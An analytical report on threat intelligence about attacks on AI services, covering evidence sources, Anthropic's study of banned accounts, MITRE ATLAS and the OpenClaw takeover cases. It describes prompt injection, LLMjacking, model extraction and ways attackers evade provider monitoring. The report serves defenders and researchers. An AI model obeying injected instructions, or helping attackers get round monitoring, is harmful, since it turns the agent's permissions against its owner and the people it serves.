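# Threat intelligence on attacks against AI services: what is observed, how it is catalogued, and how far attacks can be anticipated

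## What threat intelligence is, and what can be attacked in an AI service

Threat intelligence is evidence about attackers and their methods, analysed to support a defensive decision. The practice developed for ordinary computer networks, where the evidence might be a malicious file or a record of a break-in, and the decision might be to block an address or fix software. Attackers now also target AI services. An AI service is a deployed model together with the interfaces, gateways, tools, data and cloud accounts that people use to run and reach it.

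*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes threat intelligence as collecting, analysing and sharing information about threats so that organisations can "anticipate, detect, and respond to" attacks. Detection and response have familiar tests of success, but "anticipation" is a looser term that people use for several largely unrelated achievements.

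### From a log entry to a decision

The raw material of threat intelligence is usually mundane. In November 2026, researchers at Google and its incident-response business, Mandiant, described criminals who gather API keys, the secret strings that programs use to identify themselves to paid services, from public code on GitHub. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that one group first tested the keys with requests too small to trigger the victim's alerts.

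Suppose that a company's logs contain one such request. An analyst can't tell from the entry alone whether it came from an attacker, because a developer checking a connection produces an identical line. The analyst therefore checks whether the key is normally used from that network, whether anyone has pasted it into a public repository, and whether other keys from the same repository produced the same tiny request within the hour. If the network is unusual for that key and the other two answers are yes, somebody outside the company probably holds a working key and has not yet started running up charges. The company can then revoke the key, issue a new one, and set an alert on the first use of any key from an unfamiliar network, however small the request.

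Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023) describe this process more formally in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards. Defenders discover a trace of an attack, assess it, share it, load it into firewalls and other controls, watch for matches, react to them, and eventually retire the trace. Paine and colleagues say a trace is not much use without context. A defender who knows which attacker left it, what part it played and when it was last seen can choose sensibly between logging, monitoring and blocking. Traces need to be retired because a criminal may give up a rented address that then passes to an innocent customer, and a firewall that still blocks it produces only false alarms.

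### Indicators and techniques

The imagined log entry provides two kinds of information. The first is an indicator of compromise, an observable trace of an attack, which here is the network address behind the request. Other indicators are file hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, and odd patterns in an account. The second is the attackers' behaviour, in this case their habit of quietly testing stolen keys before using them. Analysts divide behaviour into tactics, techniques and procedures. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as gaining access. A technique is the general way of achieving that aim, such as using someone else's valid credentials. A procedure is the specific way one group did it, here with keys from GitHub and very small requests. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, follows this scheme.

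Attackers can change an address far more easily than a way of working. Security people picture the difference as a "Pyramid of Pain", in which height stands for the trouble an attacker has in changing something that defenders have learned to spot. File hashes are at the bottom, because recompiling a program or altering it trivially gives it a new hash. Above them come network addresses, domain names, the marks that an attack leaves on a machine or in its traffic, and the attacker's tools. Techniques are at the top, and abandoning one can mean devising a new attack strategy. (Paine and colleagues count techniques as the highest sort of indicator. It is clearer to keep the words apart.)

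That durability comes with more work for defenders and less precision. A hash matches one file exactly and any firewall can look for it, whereas a technique takes intensive work to diagnose and matches less precisely, as the developer's innocent connection test shows. The difference in effort is reflected in what defenders share. In January 2023, by Paine and colleagues' count, the open exchange AlienVault held about 5.5 million file hashes of one common type, 27,000 malware families and only 631 groups defined by their combined techniques. Domain names don't fit the pattern, at nearly 65 million, perhaps because some malware generates them automatically.

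Short-lived indicators are still useful, because the attacker may not bother to change them. Paine and colleagues give the example of APT33, a group that the industry considers state-sponsored. Investigators shared nine hashes and email subject lines, five addresses and seven domain names, which other organisations could use to search their own networks. The claim that techniques last longer than such indicators rests on practitioners' experience, and nobody has measured the advantage very exactly. Paine and colleagues call for research on the trade-offs between the pain an indicator causes the attacker, its fragility and its precision.

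For AI systems, the kinds of indicators in the upper part of the pyramid have names, but few have working detectors. Krawczyk and colleagues want indicators such as suspicious model weights, unusual patterns in a dataset or modified training scripts. Their concrete examples are ordinary indicators from the bottom layers: hashes of malicious model files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the repositories that hosted them and some network addresses. They discuss similarity hashing, which gives nearly identical files nearly identical fingerprints, as a way to recognise altered copies. They leave the design and testing of AI-specific indicators to future work.

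### The parts of an AI service

A question to an AI service passes through other software before it reaches a model. An application adds the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and often documents it has looked up. It sends all of this to an AI gateway, which routes requests to one or more models and usually holds the keys for them. The model accepts input and returns output through an inference interface, and it runs on machines in a cloud account. In an agent, further software acts on the output, for example by querying a database or sending a message, and feeds the result back to the model for the next step. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes a similar arrangement and adds that data from daily operation may return to the training environment, where developers use it to tune the model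 further.

That loop matters for the model weights, the numbers set during training. Attackers can poison them by interfering with training, either through corrupt examples or by changing the training process itself. Attackers can also use the inference interface for evasion, which means altering an input so that a deployed model misreads it. For example, a vision system might mistake an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign. The same interface allows model extraction, in which attackers query a model at scale to train a copy of its abilities. Companies also call this a distillation attack.

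Retrieved data can carry prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page, and direct when the user types it. Tools and agents allow a successful injection to cause actions, since a hijacked agent has whatever permissions its owner gave it. Installed packages allow supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker corrupts software, models or add-ons that the target installs. An attacker who exploits a security flaw in a gateway may obtain the keys to every model behind it. Attackers can also exploit cloud identities, meaning the service accounts and access tokens under which all of this runs, for LLMjacking, the use or resale of someone else's paid access to a language model.

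Prompt injection works because developers' instructions and outside data reach a language model through the same channel, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST. The model receives both as one run of text, so it may follow a sentence in a retrieved document if the sentence is phrased as an order. *Adversarial Machine Learning* compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a web form passes a visitor's typing to a database and the database executes part of it as a command.

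The official and commercial definitions of model extraction differ, which can mislead readers. Vassilev and colleagues define it as recovering a model's architecture or parameters. They cite work by Jagielski and others showing that exact recovery is impossible and that extracting even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive. Neither result protects a company from a competitor that only wants to train a useful model on its model's answers, which is the commercial sense of the term. The method is not in itself evidence of a crime, since developers routinely train small models on the output of their own large ones. Kiribuchi and colleagues distinguish that practice from extraction by intent and permission.

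Most taxonomies of AI attacks concentrate on the model and its data. Kiribuchi and colleagues identify eleven types of attack but assume that the operator already has general security in order, so a thief who logs in with a stolen credential falls outside their scope. That assumption is reasonable in a guide to what is new about AI, but a poor one for an operator, because LLMjackers bypass the chatbot and use exposed model endpoints or valid keys. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) has a broader inventory of assets, which includes passwords, tokens, code libraries, storage, servers and the network as well as models and datasets.

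### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

An attack on AI is an attempt to subvert, copy or steal an AI service. One example is an email with hidden text meant to hijack the recipient's AI assistant. A phishing email written by a language model is instead an attack that uses AI, and it calls for different defences.

Published reports seldom separate attacks on AI from attackers' use of AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, dealt with attackers' use of AI tools. The February edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), names both distillation and the "integration of AI for adversarial use" in its subtitle. The September 2026 edition reported a rise in thefts of companies' own models, source code and prompts, according to the Japanese outlet ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*.

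One reason for the mixture is that some of the evidence comes from companies that run models, which can find both sorts of attacker in their traffic. For its May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group drew on Mandiant's incident work, its own research and Gemini, Google's model. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes an Iranian group that asked Gemini for help with a script and in doing so exposed its command servers' domains and its encryption keys, which Google could use to disrupt the campaign. The group was using AI rather than attacking it, but a provider that watches for such requests is also well placed to notice someone copying the model.

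The other reason is that criminals steal AI to use it. Capable models are expensive to run, as TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* points out, so a stolen key may cost one company money and later help criminals attack another. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says in World Journal's *Google威脅情報小組警示* that securing these credentials also protects other organisations from a flood of cheap, autonomous attacks.

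The overlap makes totals hard to interpret. A count of "AI attacks" that includes every model-written phishing email doesn't show how often models are attacked. In February 2026, Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) led with phishing and malware. On attacks against AI, Google reported that it had not observed advanced persistent threats (well-resourced and often state-backed intruders) directly attacking frontier models or generative AI products, but had seen frequent model extraction by private-sector entities.

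### Three meanings of "anticipate"

Anticipating an attack can mean foreseeing its whole class years ahead. For example, researchers show that someone can copy a model by querying it, as Tramèr and colleagues did with several online services, and others later do it for gain. The measure of such foresight is lead time, the interval between a warning and the first recorded real attack of that kind. Foresight gives system designers and standards writers time to change the design, but it doesn't identify the attacker, the target or the date.

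A short-term warning comes days or weeks before a particular campaign or exploit and is based on signs of preparation. Paine and colleagues mention defenders who identify an attacker's infrastructure by monitoring patterns in domain registrations and using what they know of past events. An operator can respond by patching one piece of software this week instead of next month, and can check afterwards whether the attack happened.

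Early recognition means noticing an attack that has already begun, soon enough to stop its harm. For example, a defender might notice an attacker quietly testing a stolen key, or detect a malicious email campaign and use a shared filter on web addresses to cut it off before some of the recipients have clicked. The time available may be very short. Google's researchers saw LLMjacking charges pass $100,000 in a single day. Early recognition does not require prediction, and an operator could not tell from correct predictions alone which key to revoke.

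Forecasts by security companies often fit none of these meanings. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that in November 2026 Google expected criminals to refine their automated search for exposed API tokens and to exploit flaws in model-routing software. The same research had already recorded an attacker exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely known gateway. The forecast is probably right and worth heeding, but it extends an existing trend, and nobody can score it as a warning because it gives no date or target.

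## Where the evidence comes from, and what each source cannot see

The theft of a company's model key leaves evidence in several places. When a criminal queries the model with the stolen key, the model's provider records prompts that seem to come from a paying customer. The company's cloud account records the calls and, later, a bill. Someone who follows criminal forums may find an advertisement for cheap model access that doesn't name the victim. An incident responder might eventually connect this evidence, but only if the company notices the charges and asks for help.

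Published threat intelligence on AI services comes from a few observation points. Each shows some attacks much better than others, which biases the published totals.

### What model providers can record

A provider has the most direct evidence of what an attacker wanted from a model, because it can link each prompt to an account, an interface, the model's answer and any tools the model used. Automated classifiers flag suspicious traffic, investigators examine it, and the provider bans the account and sometimes publishes the case.

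A provider can see only how its own models are used. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a criminal group's exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a system administration tool. Google concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped write the exploit, because the code was full of textbook explanations and contained an invented severity score. Google did not believe the model was Gemini, but it did not name another.

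Attackers can avoid every provider by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on machines they control. DC News' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă* reports that UNC6508, an espionage group that attacked several US hospitals, escaped commercial monitoring by installing a local model on the computers it had compromised. Someone preparing an attack on an AI service could rehearse on such a model for weeks, and that service's provider might see only the finished attempt.

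Providers can see other attackers' activity, but it looks like that of ordinary customers. Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI keys during intrusions and used one for about three weeks to attack more organisations. Some attackers use gateway software to pool many accounts behind a single address, which can hide individual traffic patterns from safety monitoring, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Providers can look for the network infrastructure associated with these gateways, but legitimate developers use gateways too. Model extraction is also hard to spot because the copying works through authorised access, as iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025* notes.

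### Traces at the victim

Incident responders collect logs and files from the affected machines after an attack and reconstruct what the intruder did and in what order. This shows them consequences that a provider seldom learns about. After criminals tampered with LiteLLM and other widely used packages in March 2026, Mandiant worked on numerous cases, and Google Threat Intelligence Group could report that the criminals had taken cloud secrets from build systems and profited from them through extortion groups, none of which would appear in a log of prompts.

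These files cover only victims who noticed the intrusion, sought help and still had their logs. If a company deletes its logs after a month, a responder who arrives in the third month may be able to establish that someone stole a key, but not what the thief asked the model. Companies that deal with an intrusion privately never enter the record, and Krawczyk and colleagues warn that many attacks on AI systems go unreported.

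Targets may also misread what they see. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into one organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it to harvest thousands of credentials from third parties in under six hours. The hostile traffic reached those third parties from a legitimate organisation's addresses.

Cloud telemetry, the automatic record of activity in a cloud account, lets defenders look for attacks that nobody has reported. The security company Red Canary explains that LLMjackers may make one kind of call to list the available models and another to invoke them. An analyst can flag an account that suddenly makes both kinds of call when it has never used a model before. These records do not always include the prompt. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, found in 2024 that thieves checked the victim's logging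 settings, which show whether prompts are recorded, before using the stolen access.

Prompt injection is even harder to find in such records, because the log may show only an authorised program reading a file or sending a message, as it routinely does.

### Decoys, criminal markets and careless attackers

A honeypot, a decoy system set up to record what attackers do to it, avoids part of this difficulty. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact it, so almost every request deserves attention, and its operator can keep complete logs. It is well suited to recording automated scans for exposed model servers. But it has no real customers, employees or documents, so it won't attract attackers who have already chosen a particular company, and it can't record attempts to hijack an assistant through its owner's email. Skilled attackers may also recognise the decoy and leave.

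Researchers who read criminal markets learn what is for sale and at what price. Google's analysts found model access on sale for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) on Russian- and Chinese-language markets, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*. These prices are decent evidence of a trade, but they don't show how much the sellers sold or whose accounts they used. Sellers also lie about their products. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that some passed off jailbroken public models (models manipulated into ignoring their safety rules) as offensive tools they had built themselves.

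Some of the richest findings depend on attackers' mistakes. Google found a control server that its operators had left open to the internet while using it to manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a second open server, which ran a framework that compared web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw and attacked it with no human involved. The framework used several leading models and local ones, so any one provider's logs would have shown only part of the operation.

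Google reported in September that it had not yet observed fully autonomous pipelines in use against real targets, but its November report described this one. We can't tell from the discovery whether attackers had only just begun using such pipelines or had already been running them on password-protected servers.

### Repositories and incident databases

Package and malware repositories preserve the attackers' files. VirusTotal, a malware-analysis service, now scans every add-on published on ClawHub, the public marketplace for add-ons to the AI agent OpenClaw, for hidden payloads and unsafe embedded instructions. ClawHub uses the result to decide whether to approve the add-on, attach a warning or block it. Google Threat Intelligence Group says malicious add-ons are hard to tell from legitimate ones.

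A malware file is better evidence of what an attacker could do than of what anyone did. Google's researchers had not linked HONESTCUE, malware that uses Gemini to write part of its code, to any particular campaign. It also runs the next stage of the attack in memory without leaving the usual traces on disk, so a search for files alone would miss part of it. Malicious AI models are less well covered than ordinary malware, and Krawczyk and colleagues found few documented cases.

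Public incident databases collect cases that have already been disclosed, so they are useful for finding and comparing cases but omit attacks that companies kept private. The AI Incident Database, a community project, also covers accidents, and its contributors don't consistently fill in optional fields such as the attacker's intent. An analyst who filters by intent will therefore exclude some real attacks along with the accidents.

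### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Providers rarely explain how they turn logs into statistics, but Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) do so in some detail in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had found the accounts. The team selected these 832 from the banned accounts because it knew enough about their activities to classify them.

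The team summarised each account's activity, extracted the tactics, techniques and procedures from the summaries, and matched them to version 18 of MITRE ATT&CK, the general catalogue of attackers' behaviour on which ATLAS is modelled. This produced 13,873 recorded actions across 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics. The average was 16.7 actions per account, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques. Because these two figures are so close, an "action" is probably roughly one technique recorded once for one account, in which case the total doesn't count how often each technique was used.

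Each account also received a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points reflected the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, with Claude grading the skill. Another 35 reflected how far the model and its interface could enable the harm, and the last 30 reflected actual or potential consequences. Conventional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any factor makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they want working malware to score highly even when they know of no victim. They accept that, as a result, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

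Most of the recorded misuse was preparation, with 574 accounts (69%) using Claude to develop capabilities, mainly malware, and only 54 using it to move between machines inside a network. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed to the rise, but they also report a shift towards requests that imply the attacker is already inside a network. That shift is some evidence of a real change, though new detectors could also alter the mix of requests detected. They also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but these percentages can't establish that, because the share of higher-risk accounts can rise while the total falls.

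The ATT&CK catalogue limited what the team could find. The account with the maximum score belonged to an espionage group that had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to carry out large parts of its intrusions. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because of how its agent chained the techniques together, and ATT&CK had no entry for that. All 13,873 actions fitted existing categories, but this is weak evidence that the catalogue is complete, because the method consists of sorting summaries into those categories.

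The study measures misuse of a model rather than attacks on one, since the banned users were turning Claude against other people's systems. The same procedure would work quite well for some attacks on AI if ATLAS replaced ATT&CK. Someone who extracts a model or types a direct prompt injection sends the queries from an account that the provider can examine, summarise and ban. The procedure could also catch people who ask Claude to help attack someone else's AI service. Anthropic lists prompt injection against LiteLLM and OpenClaw installations among the methods of opportunistic criminals.

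Monitoring accounts and prompts would do badly with indirect prompt injection, because the hostile text arrives through the victim's own account and there may be no attacker's account to ban. Thieves who copy model weights from a server leave traces on that server, not in the prompts. Attackers who poison training data act before the model has received any queries.

### Equal threats, unequal records

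Such blind spots can greatly distort statistics. In an invented example, AI services suffer 1,000 credential thefts and 1,000 prompt injections in a year. Defenders detect half of the thefts, because these show up in bills and login records, but only 2% of the injections. The year's records contain 500 thefts and 20 injections, so a chart of "attacks on AI" would show 96% credential theft and 4% prompt injection, although the two were equally common.

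Dividing each count by its detection rate would correct the distortion, but nobody has published rates for attacks on AI services that would support the calculation. Small errors in the rate also matter most where detection is worst. If the true rate for injections were anywhere between 1% and 4%, the 20 records could represent anywhere from 500 to 2,000 attacks. Changes in detection rates also distort trends. If defenders went from detecting 2% of injections to 4% the following year, recorded injections would double even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

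Defenders can estimate a detection rate by staging attacks on their own systems and counting how many their monitoring catches. The estimate holds only for attacks like the staged ones, so it is of little use for methods that nobody has noticed yet.

### Vendors' interests and missing denominators

Most of the organisations with access to this evidence sell security. In November 2026, on the day Google published its quarterly threat report, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presented the findings alongside a Google product that defends against the attacks. The report, by Google Threat Intelligence Group, has an invitation to book a demonstration above its executive summary. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) links to Mandiant's consultants.

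The findings can still be true. Mandiant knows about intrusions because victims pay it to investigate them, and excluding vendor evidence would leave very little to read. A vendor's interest probably affects which cases it publishes and how it frames them more than whether the findings are accurate. Anthropic says its case studies "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. Readers who treat such a collection as a representative sample will overestimate how sophisticated the average attacker is.

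Commercial interest can also favour reassurance. A security vendor gains when threats look serious, but Google is also a model provider and gains when its models look safe. When Google reports that frontier models remain highly resilient to direct compromise, it is partly assessing its own product with evidence that outsiders can't inspect. The most dependable parts of vendor reports are those others can check, such as a named software flaw or a file hash.

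Percentages are less dependable, and their meaning can change when they are repeated. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a software vulnerability. Verizon's press release (2026) placed the same 31% "in an AI world", although the data came from 2025. The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* then said that AI had helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31% of recent breaches, which is a different claim. Changes in definition also affect percentages. Credential abuse fell to 13% of cases in the same report, but Security Point Break (2026) notes that part of the fall came from moving one kind of deception into its own category.

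Even an accurate count of attacks can't show how likely one is without a denominator. IBM's 2026 study of breach costs covered 602 organisations, all of which had suffered a breach, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, so it can estimate the cost of a breach but not the chance of having one. Sysdig reported a tenfold increase in LLMjacking requests during July 2024 without giving the starting figure. To estimate the annual risk to an exposed gateway or a customer-service agent, an operator would need to know how many such systems exist and how many of them attackers reached, and no vendor's report supplies both.

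### When sources confirm one another

Several imperfect sources can check one another, and Verizon's report relies on this idea. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches and pools data from outside contributors, which reduces its dependence on data from one company's customers. One contributor, the non-profit Center for Internet Security, has taken part for 13 years, according to its *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

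Checking sources against each other works only if they are separate, and on AI they often aren't. Verizon's section on attackers' use of AI analyses 793 accounts that broke Claude's rules, as the blogger jcmunera points out. Guru and colleagues confirm that they gave Verizon 11 months of the data and extended it to 12 for their own study, so the two publications don't corroborate each other. Similarly, an LLMjacking entry in the AI Incident Database reproduces the text of a Sysdig blog post, and an ATLAS case study mirrored by PromptRiskDB appears to concern an incident that Sysdig had also described. The entry, the case study and Sysdig's own account may therefore all rest on one company's observations.

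LLMjacking nevertheless has good independent support. Sysdig described it in 2024 and estimated that it could cost a victim over $100,000 a day. Mandiant's responders later found charges of that size at real victims, Google's analysts found stolen access for sale, and Anthropic traced a stolen key through its own records. Exaggeration by one vendor can't explain all of this. We still don't know how common the practice is, because none of these sources includes modest thefts that go unnoticed on the bill and involve keys that nobody advertises.

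Overlap between sources could in principle be used to estimate the total number of victims. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one company knows of 100 victims and another knows of 50, with 10 names on both lists. The first company has found a fifth of the second's victims. If the two searched independently, the first has probably found about a fifth of all victims, so the total is near 500. The real figure would probably be higher, since both companies are likely to find the same large, conspicuous thefts. Nobody can make this estimate from the published reports, because Google and Anthropic leave most of the victims unnamed.

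## Catalogues of attack techniques, and how MITRE ATLAS records evidence

Security companies that keep victims' names private can still compare attackers' methods if they describe those methods in the same terms. One company's "LLMjacking" may be another's "credential abuse" and a third's "resource hijacking". Catalogues of attack techniques exist to standardise these terms. The most detailed one for AI is ATLAS, from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation that also maintains the more general ATT&CK. Many people also consult ATLAS to find out which attacks are really happening, but they need to interpret it more carefully for that purpose.

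### The parts of an entry

ATLAS sorts techniques under the tactics they serve. Release 2026.07 of its data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics. Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK, such as Initial Access, Persistence and Exfiltration. The other two concern models. AI Model Access covers every form of access to a model, from full knowledge of its internals to the use of a product that contains it. AI Attack Staging covers preparations against a particular model, such as training a substitute model to practise the attack on.

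A sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique. For example, Machine Compromise is the technique of taking over a computer through its AI components. One of its sub-techniques, MITRE's *Local AI Agent*, covers agents that run on the machine and can already execute commands, read files and manage passwords.

Each entry also lists the kinds of system concerned (predictive, generative or agentic AI, or the enterprise around them) and any equivalent in ATT&CK. MITRE links techniques to mitigations, which are defensive measures, and to case studies. A case study describes one attack as a series of steps and assigns each step to a technique. MITRE announced in its release note *October 2021* (2021) that technique pages would draw their examples from these steps.

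Defenders need more than a definition to detect an attack. MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, links attack techniques to the artifacts they touch, such as files and processes. D3FEND's page for the technique, MITRE's *Machine Compromise*, lists no artifacts yet and includes a request for contributions. ATT&CK's detection material is much more developed. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK's October 2026 release contained 1,770 analytics, or detection rules, for enterprise systems.

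Version 5.0.0, released in September 2025, added a label for the evidence behind each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of maturity:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked on a realistic AI system, either in a demonstration or in a red-team exercise, where experts play the attacker.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it against an AI system in a real incident.

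These labels depend on documented cases, which sometimes produces odd results. MITRE rates searching journals and conference proceedings for a target's research as only Feasible, even though anyone can read a journal. It rates searching preprints (papers posted before peer review) as Demonstrated, most likely because somebody has documented doing this in an exercise and nobody has documented searching journals or proceedings.

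A technique needs only one real incident to be labelled Realized, so the label doesn't distinguish a technique that attackers used once from one they use every day. A broad technique can also have a higher label than its sub-techniques. MITRE rates acquiring public AI artifacts as Realized, but rates acquiring public datasets, one of its sub-techniques, as Demonstrated. Someone who checks only the broad entry could conclude that attackers have already used a sub-technique that only researchers have demonstrated.

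### Growth, and the trouble with totals

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a joint project of MITRE, Microsoft and others. Cardiff University, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and several other organisations joined for the second version in spring 2021. MITRE says the partners also chose the present name then. The website opened that June. According to MITRE's *June 2021* (2021), the partners had imported 14 of the 16 tactics from ATT&CK.

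MITRE later replaced the imports with versions written for AI, ten of them in January 2022. It did not add Lateral Movement, the tactic of moving from one system to another, until October 2025. The new entry describes AI agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. The number of tactics is the same as in 2021, although the catalogue has changed a good deal.

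| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | – | – |

The May 2026 figure comes from *mitre atlas*, an automated capture of MITRE's data. Release 2026.07 has the same modification date, 27 May, so the total is probably still 101.

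Published totals often disagree, partly because some writers include sub-techniques and others don't. The November 2025 release had 84 techniques without sub-techniques and 140 with them. The May 2026 total of 101 almost certainly excludes sub-techniques, since MITRE would otherwise have deleted more than a quarter of the catalogue in six months. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) instead describes a project that added or revised more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The numbering is also consistent with this. Techniques are numbered from zero, and each sub-technique uses its parent's number plus a suffix. Machine Compromise is number 112, which leaves room for 101 current techniques and some gaps.

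Other pages attach a total to the wrong release. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* assigns the 84 techniques to version 5.1.0, from November 2025. LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* gives the same 84, and 42 case studies, for version 5.4.0, from February 2026. Case study numbers also start at zero, so 42 studies would end at number 41. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, contributed number 42 to the first update of 2026, so the LatticeFlow total must be from 2025. Counting the same way, there were about 52 case studies in February 2026, if MITRE had withdrawn none.

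Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 adversarial attacks from a "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset", 53.6% of which targeted the model itself. Those 500 records can't be ATLAS case studies, because ATLAS had only about a tenth as many.

The number of techniques in ATLAS rose by 27% between September and November 2025, but this is weak evidence of any change in what attackers do. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, so the catalogue may well grow faster even if attackers' behaviour stays the same.

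### Encoding the OpenClaw cases

In late January and early February 2026, researchers showed four ways to take over OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own devices and talk to through their usual messaging apps. MITRE (2026) described all four in ATLAS terms and published the results on 9 February, six days after the last case.

The first case began when a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. This step belongs to the tactic Reconnaissance. The OpenClaw project's own threat model, *MITRE ATLAS framework*, lists scanning for exposed installations under the technique Active Scanning. Getting in through an open panel belongs to the tactic Initial Access. The researcher then read the agent's configuration file, which held credentials for the applications connected to the agent. This step belongs to the tactic Credential Access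 and the technique Credentials from AI Agent Configuration.

Finally, the researcher typed instructions into the panel's chat window, and the agent carried them out with its installed skills. ATLAS classes the typed instructions as direct prompt injection, under Execution, and the agent's use of its skills as AI Agent Tool Invocation. The researcher gained root access (full administrative control) inside the container that separates the agent from the rest of the machine. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, a copy of the case study under OpenClaw's earlier name, divides the attack more finely, into ten steps, and classes the case as an exercise.

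Encoding the case as a list of techniques makes it useful to people who have never installed OpenClaw. For example, the operator of a different agent can check whether its configuration file also holds readable credentials. But the list doesn't show that hundreds of panels were exposed, which is probably what OpenClaw users most needed to know that week.

MITRE next drew the four attacks as paths on a single graph. The second started from a poisoned add-on. In the third, one click on a crafted link let a web page change the agent's settings, turn off its requests for user confirmation and run commands on the host machine. In the fourth, hidden text on a web page made the agent run a script that planted instructions in the agent's future system prompts. The attacks start differently but share later techniques, notably prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration.

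Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these shared techniques "chokepoints". They are attractive places to defend because an operator who can't block every way in may still be able to block a technique that several attacks use. One of MITRE's mitigations is to restrict the agent's tools while it handles untrusted data. This would hinder the hostile web page in the fourth case, and perhaps the poisoned add-on too if the agent treated add-ons as untrusted.

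However, attackers do not always need a technique that many paths share. In the first case, the researcher could read the credentials in the configuration file without asking the agent to do anything, so restricting the agent's tools would have left the credentials exposed. MITRE looked for the techniques that occurred most often, but a proper test for a chokepoint would remove the technique from the graph and check whether any path still reached the attacker's goal. For one of the shared techniques, changing the agent's configuration, MITRE's table of mitigations listed only "Still Under Investigation".

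The sample is also small and includes no criminals. Sundar describes the chokepoints as techniques that adversaries rely on, but researchers found or staged all four attacks. MITRE suggests using maturity as a proxy for likelihood in the real world. Its table rates supply-chain compromise and exfiltration through an agent's tools as Realized, and everything else as Demonstrated. Maturity is a sensible way to decide what to look at first, but it is a poor estimate of likelihood because an incident involving some other product is enough for a Realized rating.

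### What CrowdStrike's percentages count

CrowdStrike, a security company, used ATLAS to count the hostile activity its threat hunters observed between July 2025 and June 2026. The three most common tactics in its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) were Resource Development, Initial Access and AI Model Access. Techniques under AI Model Access made up 16% of all ATLAS techniques observed, and those under Impact made up 8%. The most common Impact technique was Cost Harvesting, in which attackers drive up the victim's AI bill.

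CrowdStrike counted techniques, and a single intrusion can involve many, so the first percentage does not mean that one attack in six was on a model. CrowdStrike also combined attacks on AI with attacks that use AI. Resource Development, for example, includes obtaining generative AI to write commands, which CrowdStrike says is the most common way attackers adopt AI.

This combination can change the percentages even when attacks on AI haven't changed. Suppose that hunters record 100 observations of techniques in one year, 16 of them under AI Model Access. The next year, attackers attack the same number of models but use chatbots more often to write scripts, which adds 60 observations under Resource Development. AI Model Access falls from 16% to 10%, and a reader might wrongly conclude that models had become safer.

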